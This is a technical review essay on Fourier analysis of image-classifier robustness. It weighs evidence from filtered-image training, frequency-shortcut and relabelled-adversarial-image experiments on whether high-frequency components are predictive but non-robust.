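# Are high-frequency image components predictive but non-robust? Fourier analysis of adversarial and corruption robustness

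## Spatial frequency, robustness and the claim under test

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples, and they can match or exceed human accuracy on standard test sets. They also make mistakes that people do not, because random noise, fog, or pixel changes too faint to notice can switch a classifier's answer from correct to wrong while its confidence stays high.

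One influential explanation for the fragility of image networks concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image, measured in cycles per image. Fur and grass vary more quickly than a clear sky. On this account, fast-varying, or high-frequency, detail in photographs carries real information about the category, so networks learn to use it, but the detail is so faint that a small disturbance can wipe it out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version for convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. They observed that these networks pick up high-frequency components almost imperceptible to people, and suggested this as a possible explanation for the networks' fragility.

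Recent papers still give versions of this account. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, describe the features that make networks fragile as subtle, high-frequency patterns that predict labels, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) attributes the vulnerability of convolutional networks to their use of high-frequency texture. *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*, however, treats the link between deliberate attacks and high-frequency noise as a common misconception, and reports that the frequencies involved depend on the dataset.

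### Images as sums of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, each running across the image in one direction at one spatial frequency. Every wave gets a coefficient that records its strength and its position. For an image X with H rows and W columns, the coefficient of the wave that completes k cycles from top to bottom and l cycles from left to right is

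F(k, l) = (1/√(HW)) · Σ X(h, w) · e^(−2πi(kh/H + lw/W))

where the sum runs over every row h and column w, and i is the square root of −1. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, use this form and apply it separately to the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. The transform loses nothing, since an inverse transform turns the coefficients back into the same pixels.

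For example, a row of four pixels with values 10, 12, 10, 12 is the sum of a constant 11 and an alternation −1, +1, −1, +1. The constant has frequency zero. The alternation completes two cycles in four pixels, which is the fastest variation possible because a cycle needs at least one bright and one dark pixel. With the scaling above, the transform gives a coefficient of 22 for the constant, −2 for the alternation and zero for everything else. The squared pixel values and the squared coefficients both add up to 488. By Parseval's theorem, these two sums are equal for every image.

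A low-pass filter keeps only the frequencies below a cutoff. With a cutoff below two cycles, it turns this row into 11, 11, 11, 11, removing the alternation. A high-pass filter keeps only the frequencies above the cutoff and returns −1, +1, −1, +1, the row's high-frequency component. On real images, the shape of the cutoff varies between studies. Jo and Bengio keep the coefficients inside a circle around frequency zero, while Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, keep those inside a square, so a "radius" from one study and a "bandwidth" from another are not the same quantity.

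Some studies instead use the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It represents the image using only cosine waves, whose frequencies increase in steps of half a cycle across the image, and its coefficients are real numbers, while Fourier coefficients are complex. It also treats the image as if it were mirrored at each border, which avoids the artificial jump that the Fourier transform creates by joining the right edge to the left. The two transforms separate detail slightly differently. For the row 10, 12, 10, 12, the cosine coefficients are about 22, −0.77, 0 and −1.85, so roughly 85% of the alternation's energy is in the highest-frequency coefficient and the rest is in a much lower one. This difference hardly matters for broad bands but can matter for claims about a single frequency. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) notes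 that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used the directions of the cosine basis in 2020 to measure how far an image must move before a classifier changes its answer.

Natural images spread their energy unevenly over these waves. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six outdoor scenes without buildings or roads and found that amplitude falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Power, the square of amplitude, therefore falls roughly as 1/f². Six photographs is a small sample, and Field expected exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky, but later measurements agree. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, reviewed them and found that the exponent for power is typically near 2. The cause is less settled. One common proposal is that scenes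 look statistically alike at every scale, which requires a power law. Another is that edges, which have a 1/f² power spectrum, dominate photographs.

Under this law, a wave at 16 cycles per image has about a sixteenth of the amplitude, and a 256th of the power, of a wave at one cycle. Fine detail as a whole still carries substantial energy. Field showed that a 1/f² spectrum puts equal energy into every octave, or doubling of frequency. The octave from 8 to 16 cycles contains about 64 times as many coefficients as the octave from 1 to 2, so each coefficient has much less energy on average.

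"High frequency" is always relative to this spectrum. Random noise that is independent at each pixel has equal power at all frequencies, but Yin and colleagues class it as a high-frequency disturbance because it has a far larger share of its energy in fine detail than a natural image does.

What counts as "high frequency" also depends on the size of the pixel grid. Most of the evidence in this field comes from CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in a thousand classes that researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles along one axis, and an ImageNet crop can hold 112. A pattern of 16 cycles per image is therefore the finest detail possible in CIFAR-10 but rather coarse in ImageNet. Jo and Bengio set their cutoff for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 11, and Zhang and colleagues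 set one of theirs for ImageNet at 50, so the two filters remove different content although both remove "high frequencies".

### Disturbances and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model misclassify it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits the discovery to 2014 work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. In this literature, an "attack" is a procedure that searches for such a change. The model's accuracy under attack is an estimate of its worst-case accuracy. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because a weak attack may miss changes that a better one would find.

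Researchers define a "small" perturbation by a budget, ε, which is the largest allowed size of the change in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Zhang and colleagues use ImageNet models trained for ℓ2 budgets between 0.5 and 3 and for ℓ∞ budgets of 1 and 4 brightness steps out of 255. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop changes each by about two thirds of a brightness step. The same budget concentrated on one value could change it from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 steps rules out such a large change to one value, but a perturbation that changes every value by 4 steps has an ℓ2 size of about 6. Budgets in different norms are therefore hard to rank, and a robustness figure means little without its norm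 and ε.

By Parseval's theorem, a perturbation has the same ℓ2 norm whether it is computed over pixels or over Fourier coefficients, so an ℓ2 budget lets an adversary change a coefficient by the same amount at any frequency. The image's own coefficients get smaller as frequency rises, so a perturbation that would barely change a coefficient at one cycle per image can swamp or reverse one at 16 cycles. This argument is not exact for the ℓ∞ norm, which the Fourier transform does not preserve.

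Common corruptions are image degradations, such as noise, blur, fog, low contrast and compression, that are not designed to fool a model. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the usual benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, in 2019. These benchmarks apply a range of corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The corruptions affect different frequencies. Noise adds fine detail and many blurs remove it, while fog and low contrast act mostly on slow variation across the image. Methods that help with one group can hurt with the other.

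The standard remedy for adversarial perturbations is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a score for how wrong its outputs are, on unmodified training images. Adversarial training first perturbs each image, within the budget, to raise the current model's loss, then adjusts the network on the perturbed image. It minimises the average of max L(x + δ, y), where L is the loss, x the image, y its label, and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. Some versions mix clean and perturbed images. A standard-trained model is one trained without this or any other robustness treatment.

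### Useful features and robust features

The vocabulary of the debate comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take the simplest case, two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For convenience they shift and scale each feature so that its mean is zero and its variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

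E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the distribution of images and labels. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

with the minimum over all δ within the budget. (Strictly it is an infimum, which covers cases where no single worst perturbation exists.) A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition on clean images for some ρ clearly above zero, but under attack its average falls below zero. An adversary can turn it against the label.

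The loss in ordinary training depends only on how well features correlate with labels on clean images, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a classifier will use any predictive signal it can find, including signals that mean nothing to people. They support this with an experiment in which networks learn from images whose labels look wrong to a human. They describe the features classifiers use this way as "highly predictive". Some statements of the frequency claim use "predictable" instead, meaning that the components help to predict the label, not that the components can themselves be predicted.

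Frequency is not part of these definitions. Zhang and colleagues, like others, cite Ilyas and colleagues for the statement that non-robust features are high-frequency patterns. But a fragile low-frequency feature would fit the formal framework equally well, so the connection to frequency is a separate empirical claim.

The definition also has a gap, which *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) exposed using linear features, or weighted sums of pixels. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the robust usefulness of a linear feature with weights a is its correlation with the label minus ε‖a‖₂/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The subtracted term is large for faint directions because their σ is small. A feature can therefore be built by adding a strong, robust, predictive coefficient to a heavily magnified one that is faint and unrelated to the label. The sum still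 correlates with the label because of the robust coefficient, but a tiny perturbation to the faint one can reverse it. The definition classes this sum as a useful, non-robust feature, although nothing fragile in it is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and replied that their experiments, unlike their definitions, exclude such mixtures.

### A worked example with two coefficients

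Suppose an image has only two coefficients, one low-frequency and one high-frequency, in an orthonormal basis (perpendicular axes of unit length). The distance between two images is then the same whether measured in coefficients or in pixels. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The low-frequency coefficient has size 4, and its sign matches the label's 90% of the time. The high-frequency coefficient has size 0.2, and its sign always matches the label's.

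A classifier that uses only the low-frequency coefficient is right 90% of the time. On the images it gets right, its margin, the distance to the nearest point where its answer flips, is 4. A classifier that uses only the high-frequency coefficient is always right, but its margin is 0.2. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each coefficient flips the sign of the high-frequency one about 16% of the time and almost never flips the sign of the low-frequency one.

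A classifier cannot get both advantages by using both coefficients. It reaches 100% accuracy only if the high-frequency coefficient determines the label whenever the two disagree, which requires a weight more than 20 times as large. With weights of 1 and 40, the score is 4 + 8 = 12 when the coefficients agree and 8 − 4 = 4 in favour of the right label when they disagree. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, about 40, gives margins of about 0.3 and 0.1.

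| Classifier reads | Clean accuracy | Margin when correct | Accuracy with noise of standard deviation 0.2 | Accuracy against the worst perturbation, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency only | 90% | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| High frequency only | 100% | 0.2 | 84% | 0% |
| Both, weighted 1 to 40 | 100% | 0.1 or 0.3 | 91% | 0% |

This fragility comes from the data, so any classifier with perfect accuracy on them will have it, linear or not. An image with coefficients 4 and 0.2 and an image with coefficients 4 and −0.2 have different labels but are only 0.4 apart. A classifier that labels both correctly must switch its answer somewhere between them, so at least one of them has a margin of 0.2 or less.

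As Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness, the low-frequency coefficient has a usefulness of 0.8 and the high-frequency coefficient a usefulness of 1. Goh's formula gives their robust usefulness under an attack budget ε as 0.8 − ε/4 and 1 − 5ε. The low-frequency coefficient has the higher robust usefulness when ε is above about 0.04, and the high-frequency coefficient counts as non-robust only when ε is above 0.2. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the budget, so the label can't be applied to a frequency alone.

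The table also shows that good performance under random noise and good performance under attack are different properties, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the classifier that uses both coefficients does slightly better than the one that ignores the fragile coefficient, although a deliberate perturbation of size 0.5 defeats the two-coefficient classifier every time. Noise only sometimes points in the harmful direction, and the fragile coefficient is still useful the rest of the time.

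### Three claims in one

The statement that high-frequency components are "predictive but non-robust", along with the remedy people usually propose, combines three claims that could each be true or false independently.

One claim is that high-frequency components are predictive. The direct test is whether a classifier given only these components can label unseen images better than chance. Even a clear success would not show how much an ordinary model, which is given the whole image, relies on them.

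High frequencies can be predictive on average and still mislead a model on particular images. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard-trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with an adversarially trained version on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The standard-trained model misclassified 2,140 images that the other classified correctly. Removing high frequencies with a low-pass filter of radius 50 corrected 31.8% of these errors, or about 680. Because these images were chosen for the model's errors, its accuracy on them could only rise. Among the 33,071 images that both models had classified correctly, the same filter made the standard-trained model misclassify 14.9%, or about 4,900, far more than it corrected in the first group.

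Another claim is that high-frequency components are non-robust, meaning that a perturbation within a stated budget can destroy or reverse their correlation with the label. The 1/f spectrum makes this plausible because high-frequency components have low amplitude, but low amplitude alone could explain the fragility. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, describes non-robust features as low-amplitude, high-frequency directions, then builds artificial data with 30 features of amplitude 6 and 70 of amplitude 0.2. Adversarial training made a small network drop exactly the 70 low-amplitude features. However, the features in that experiment have no spatial frequency, and the network's task was to reproduce its input, not to classify it. The result supports a link between fragility and low amplitude, which coincides with high frequency in photographs.

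Real images also look less tidy than the two-coefficient example. Goh took the principal directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs and plotted how useful and how robust each one was. The high-frequency directions were less robust, as the account predicts, but they were also less useful, and no single direction was both highly predictive and fragile. Goh could still build such a feature by adding many weak directions together. In the same way, if 100 independent coefficients each match the label 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. If high frequencies are strongly predictive, it may well be because many faint coefficients are predictive together, which a probe that tests one frequency at a time could miss.

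The last, practical claim is that removing high frequencies would make models robust. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020), an article on the work of Wang and colleagues, moves directly from the link between high frequencies and vulnerability to attempts to make a network more robust by smoothing its learned filters. This inference holds only if the components that remain are themselves robust. They are in the worked example, where the low-frequency coefficient is set to size 4, but even there the removal lowers clean accuracy by ten points. If that coefficient had size 0.3, a classifier restricted to it would still fail against a perturbation budget of 0.5. An adversary who can no longer exploit high frequencies can use the whole budget to perturb low frequencies, and how much damage that does depends on how the model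 uses them.

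## Training classifiers on filtered images

To test directly whether a frequency band predicts the label, researchers train and test a classifier on images that contain only that band. Filtering only the test images instead shows how much worse an ordinary model performs when a band is removed, while filtering only the training images shows whether what a network learns from one band generalizes to unfiltered images. Several apparent disagreements in this literature come from comparing results from different designs.

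### Low frequencies on their own

Jo and Bengio ran all of these designs at once, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of 32-by-32 photographs of house-number digits. They made two filtered copies of each dataset. The first is low-pass, with a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps 377 and 61 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel. For the second they set each coefficient to zero with a probability of 10%, drawing the pattern once and applying it to every image. They picked these settings so that the objects stayed recognisable, as judged by eye. Then they trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested every network on all versions. The 200-layer networks made these errors on CIFAR-10:

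| Trained on | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass, radius 11 | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three versions | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The network trained on ordinary images loses 18 points of accuracy when the high frequencies are removed, and the one trained on randomly filtered images loses 28. Depth makes little difference, as the losses with 92 layers are 20 and 28 points. The pattern is the same on SVHN, but the largest loss is about 8 points. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn the surface statistics of their training images rather than the objects in them.

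The second row of the table shows how much high frequencies contribute to accuracy more clearly than the gaps do. A network that never saw anything beyond radius 11 has a 7.07% error rate on low-pass images, compared with 5.22% for the ordinary network on unfiltered images. High frequencies therefore add less than two points of accuracy to what the low frequencies already provide. The ordinary network loses 18 points without them, which reflects its reliance on high frequencies and its unfamiliarity with filtered images much more than lost information. Training on all three versions of the images removes nearly all of this loss. The effect of unfamiliarity is not limited to high frequencies, since deleting a random tenth of the spectrum lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by six points.

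Jo and Bengio doubted that training on all versions of the images had taught the network anything deeper. They compared it to adversarial training, which does not necessarily protect against other kinds of attack, and expected that some new filter would produce another generalization gap.

Yin and colleagues report comparable figures for networks trained with a filter in front of them. On CIFAR-10, a square low-pass filter that keeps waves of up to 7 cycles along each axis, or 22% of the coefficients, lowers clean accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, a filter that keeps up to 22 cycles, only 4% of the coefficients, lowers it from 76.2% to 70.8%. In each of these cases, low frequencies contain most of what a network can learn, and the fine detail adds between two and six points of accuracy. The section on filtering as a defence covers how such networks perform on corrupted images.

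### High frequencies on their own

High-frequency detail can carry a lot of information and still add little to the low frequencies, because the two may carry much of the same information. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered images. With severe low-pass filtering, the images look like simple blobs of colour, and the model still classifies more than 30% of them correctly. With severe high-pass filtering, the images are almost invisible to people, and accuracy is about 50%. Guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%, so high frequencies are predictive even on their own.

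The two figures do not show which band matters more, because the filters were not matched for severity. When Yin and colleagues varied the strength of the filter, accuracy dropped much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) likewise finds that removing the highest frequencies reduces accuracy least on CIFAR-10, and cites several ImageNet studies that agree. But the order depends on the task. In the texture-driven tasks that paper mainly studies, removing low frequencies can raise accuracy on test images from the same distribution. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports something similar for fine-grained classification, where the classes look much alike. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) collapsed under strong low-pass filtering but declined only gradually under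 high-pass filtering. The filters had equal kernel sizes but may not have removed equal amounts of information.

High-pass images still contain outlines, so Yin's 50% does not prove that networks use patterns alien to human vision. An edge is a sudden jump in pixel values, and it is made up of waves of many frequencies. For example, removing the constant and the one-cycle wave from a row of eight pixels with values 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20 leaves roughly −2.5, 1, 1, −2.5, 2.5, −1, −1, 2.5. The jump in the middle is half as high as before but in the same place. (Another appears where the end of the row joins its beginning.) The low-pass image contains the other half of the jump. Outlines therefore survive both filters, which would explain how either band can support good accuracy while adding little to the other.

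High-pass images are hard to see partly because their contrast is low. Yin and colleagues had to rescale them to unit variance to show them properly in print. Such images contain fine texture, outlines and stranger patterns, and the accuracy figure does not show which of these the classifier uses.

In the example row, the sharp cutoff also adds ripples to areas that were flat, an effect known as ringing. The ripples don't indicate the label, but they are new to a network trained on images without them, so they, rather than missing detail, may explain some of the 18-point loss in Jo and Bengio's experiment. A gradual cutoff produces less ringing but lets some of the unwanted frequencies through. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compares the two cutoffs on the task of identifying which dataset an image came from. Accuracy was high with the gradual high-pass filter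 even at strict thresholds, and the paper names the leakage as a likely cause.

In the same comparison, accuracy with the sharp high-pass filter was higher at a threshold of 150 than at 115. The images filtered at 150 cannot contain more information, because they keep only a subset of the frequencies kept at 115. The paper suggests that at 115, stronger but less informative frequencies masked the more informative ones just above them. Since a network can miss a faint signal, accuracy on filtered images is only a lower limit on how much information a frequency band contains.

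Rescaling helps a network find weak high-frequency signals. Wang, Wu and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals during training, has this effect in ordinary networks. In their experiments, networks with batch normalisation picked up more high-frequency content. Rescaling the images preserves their information but hides how easily noise can corrupt it. If a coefficient of size 0.2 is magnified twentyfold before noise is added, the noise has to be twenty times larger to flip its sign. Good accuracy on magnified high-pass images is therefore evidence that the detail is predictive, but it doesn't show whether the detail is robust.

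### Testing on complete images

Wang, Wu and colleagues got results that seem to contradict Yin's. They split CIFAR-10 images at a radius r, rescaled each part to the usual range of pixel values, and trained a ResNet-18 on only one part. They evaluated it on the original test images.

| Radius r | Test accuracy after training on low frequencies | Test accuracy after training on high frequencies |
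|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The paper takes the table to show that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" than high ones, and uses this to explain why networks learn low frequencies first. But the high-frequency column measures whether a network trained without low frequencies can classify images that contain them, not whether high frequencies predict the labels of unseen images.

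The two-coefficient images of the previous section show why it may not. Their low-frequency coefficient has size 4 and matches the label 90% of the time, while their high-frequency coefficient has size 0.2 and always matches. If a linear classifier trains on the high-frequency part alone, magnified to size 4, it ends with a weight of 1 on that coefficient. Its weight on the low-frequency coefficient stays at its small random starting value, say 0.1 or −0.1, because the input there is always zero.

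On unseen high-pass images this classifier is always right. On a complete image, the high-frequency coefficient returns to its natural size and contributes 0.2 to the score, while the low-frequency coefficient contributes 0.4 in either direction. The answer therefore depends on the low-frequency weight, which was never trained. If that weight is positive, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and if it is negative, 10%. Averaged over many random starts, the classifier does no better than guessing. In the opposite case, where the classifier trains on low frequencies, the untrained weight contributes 0.02 against a signal of 4, too little to change the answer.

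Filters in a real network respond to many frequencies at once, which complicates the details, but the imbalance in amplitude is the same. The high-frequency column is therefore compatible with a highly predictive high-frequency band. This design measures transfer to full images, whereas Yin's measures the information within a band.

The low-frequency column also needs careful interpretation. The same set-up reaches about 86% when trained on complete images, so training on low frequencies at r = 12 lowers accuracy by about ten points. Jo and Bengio's networks lost only about one point in the same kind of transfer, even with a slightly stricter radius of 11. Their networks were far deeper and were trained on randomly flipped and cropped images. Neither paper isolates the cause, but the difference is large enough that the percentages in the table reflect the choice of network and training method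 as much as they reflect CIFAR-10.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, used a milder version of the transfer design and compared datasets. They divided the 64 frequencies of an 8-by-8 cosine transform into four bands, from lowest to highest. During training they set a random share of one band to zero, and they tested on complete images. They trained 36 models per dataset, one for each combination of nine drop rates and four bands. Dropping 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, about 10 on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and about 35 on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

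The 2-point loss is surprisingly small given the 20% accuracy that Wang, Wu and colleagues found after removing everything within a radius of 4. One possible reason is that dropping 90% of the band at random leaves a tenth of it, which may be enough to train the weights that go untrained when the whole band is removed.

Maiya and colleagues take the spread from 2 to 35 points as a sign that the importance of each band depends on the dataset. That seems right, but the datasets differ in resolution and number of classes as well as in content. Resolution alone can shift a relative cutoff considerably. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), which studies images altered to spoil the training of any network that uses them, equates the lowest 5% of frequencies along each axis of an ImageNet image with about the lowest 34% in CIFAR-10. Without a test on the same images at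 several resolutions, we cannot attribute the 35 points to the content of ImageNet's images.

### Images that a network classifies by their detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency components at r = 12 and tested a ResNet-18 trained on unfiltered images on both. They show eight images for which the network classifies the original and the high-frequency component correctly but misclassifies the low-frequency component. To a person, the low-frequency component looks almost like the original, and the high-frequency component is barely visible.

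The authors chose these eight images because they are striking. In the AIhub article, lead author Haohan Wang says about 600 images behave this way, which is 6% if all of them belong to the 10,000-image test set. He says the group argues only that nothing in ordinary training restricts networks to low frequencies, not that networks particularly favour high ones. He also concedes that the high-frequency detail may be specific to a dataset, in which case a model that uses it could do worse on similar images from elsewhere.

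Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether any faint remainder of an image would produce such cases. They repeated the split with a singular value decomposition, which writes the pixel grid as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, each the product of one column profile and one row profile. When they separated the strong patterns from the weak ones, they found far fewer images in which the weak part alone gave the right answer. This supports the view that spatial frequency matters, and not just faintness. However, they give no count and do not match the energy of the weak part to that of the high-frequency part, so the control is suggestive at best.

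### Fitting the training images without predicting new ones

In the band-training experiment, the networks trained on high frequencies reached 94% to 99% accuracy on their own training images. This accuracy proves little, because a network can also memorise its training images. In another experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, so that nothing in an image predicted its label. A ResNet-18 still learned the shuffled labels, although it needed 300 passes through the data instead of 100.

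Each network was tested during training on low-pass copies of the training images. With the true labels, the network classified around 40% of the r = 4 copies correctly after the first epoch. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing that worked on those copies. The proposed explanation is that true labels correlate with coarse structure, which a network learns first, whereas memorising individual images doesn't favour one frequency band over another. Fine detail helps distinguish individual images, whether or not it helps distinguish classes.

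In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) trained classifiers on STL-10, a ten-class dataset with larger images than CIFAR-10 and only 5,000 labelled training images. They split the spectrum at 0.3 of its normalised range and replaced one band of each image with the same band from randomly chosen training images. A ResNet-18 could fit the training set from either band. The network that had to rely on high frequencies generalised poorly to the validation images. The one that relied on low frequencies generalised better and was more robust to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Luo (2025) presents the experiment again in the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*.

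Filling the gap usefully keeps the images' spectrum natural-looking. It also makes it harder to classify the images from their high frequencies, because each one then has strong low-frequency content from another object. If each training image keeps the same borrowed content throughout training, the network could even use that content to memorise the images.

Luo and colleagues infer from the poor generalisation that high-frequency signals "are not robust". In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, however, a band that fits the training images but fails on new, unperturbed ones is a poor predictor, which is a different failing. Taken at face value, then, the STL-10 result is evidence against high-frequency components being predictive, and it leaves open whether they are robust. Yin's ImageNet result suggests that they are predictive. It is better evidence on whether the information exists, because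 it comes from a much larger training set and a test without misleading content in the other band. The STL-10 result suggests that a network may not extract that information from a few thousand pictures that also contain a stronger signal.

Luo's thesis includes a more direct test of fragility. Small convolutional networks trained on high-pass CIFAR-10 images, with a normalised cutoff of 0.5, had larger input gradients than those trained on low-pass images, so a small change to the input changes their output more. This fits the claim that high frequencies are non-robust. But high-pass images are also fainter, and without a comparison at equal contrast, low amplitude alone could again explain the larger gradients.

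### Frequency shortcuts

All of these experiments cut the spectrum into broad bands and average over classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, instead looked for what they call frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise one class.

The first experiments used artificial 32-by-32 images in four classes, one of which contained waves from only a single frequency band. The band differed across the four datasets, ranging from lowest to highest. Networks always learned to recognise this class first, even when its waves all came from the highest band. Networks thus start with whatever separates the classes most easily, rather than having a fixed preference for low frequencies early in training. In photographs, the easiest feature to use is usually coarse structure.

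The experiment on natural images used ten ImageNet classes. For each class, frequencies were removed from the pictures one at a time, and only the 5% whose removal most increased the network's loss were kept. A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras from these frequencies alone, but it also labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras when they were filtered the same way. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%. Zebra pictures have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, as expected from their stripes, and the network seems to have learned little else about them. It labelled only about 3% of drawings, toys and other renditions of horses as zebras, although horses have a similar shape without the stripes.

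Some shortcuts don't depend on texture. After being trained on images with their textures replaced, the network recognised 98% of Siamese cats when the images were filtered to 5% of their frequencies, apparently by shape. With the same filter, it also misclassified 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. Larger networks and common forms of data augmentation changed which classes had shortcuts but did not eliminate the shortcuts.

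Removing one frequency at a time misses frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested random combinations, kept those with the lowest loss, and refined them in stages. On the same ten classes, with about 5% of the spectrum, recognition of oxen rose from 2% with the old search to 90% with the new one, and recognition of airliners rose from 8% to 88%. Predictive information can evidently be spread over many coefficients that look unimportant one by one, a possibility that Goh's analysis of CIFAR-10 had already raised.

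The new search was also fast enough to cover all thousand ImageNet classes, and it found shortcuts in convolutional networks and in transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Very strong shortcuts are rare. With a ResNet-18, only the class "window screen" reached 90% recognition from its selected frequencies. The network recognised 94% of the filtered window screens but only 66% of the unfiltered ones. The authors infer that the shortcut has kept the network from learning other features of the class. Heavy filtering may also leave a mesh-like pattern on any picture, which the network then classifies as a window screen. The 2023 study guarded against this by counting false positives, but the 2025 measure of shortcuts uses only the share of correct recognitions, so it cannot rule this out.

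The effect of shortcuts on accuracy depended on the test. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than the rest on ordinary ImageNet images and on ImageNet-C, which preserves much of the texture, but lower accuracy on renditions such as cartoons and paintings, which do not. They also had higher accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness steps out of 255, and the network with the most shortcuts withstood the attack best. The authors interpret this as showing that shortcut features are robust to adversarial noise. The evidence is thin, because a one-step attack is weak and the same classes were already easier to classify. Still, the result weighs somewhat against the assumption that a texture cue people would not rely on must also be fragile.

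## Training on relabelled adversarial images

A filter selects part of an image by its frequency, whether or not that part is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues instead selected by fragility, building training sets in which only small adversarial perturbations indicated the correct classes. They then tested whether networks could learn from these sets.

### Building the training sets

In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and perturbed the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that this network classified it as the target. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that budget changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. They then replaced each true label with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary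 pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and measured its accuracy on the unmodified test set.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, they drew each target uniformly from all classes, so an image's visible content does not predict its new label. In the deterministic version, they relabelled each class as the next one on the list, so every dog image got the label "frog". The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learns from it will classify unmodified images of dogs as frogs.

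| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 3, combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups. Its baseline is less clear because 118 of those classes are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, always answering "dog" would be right more than half the time.

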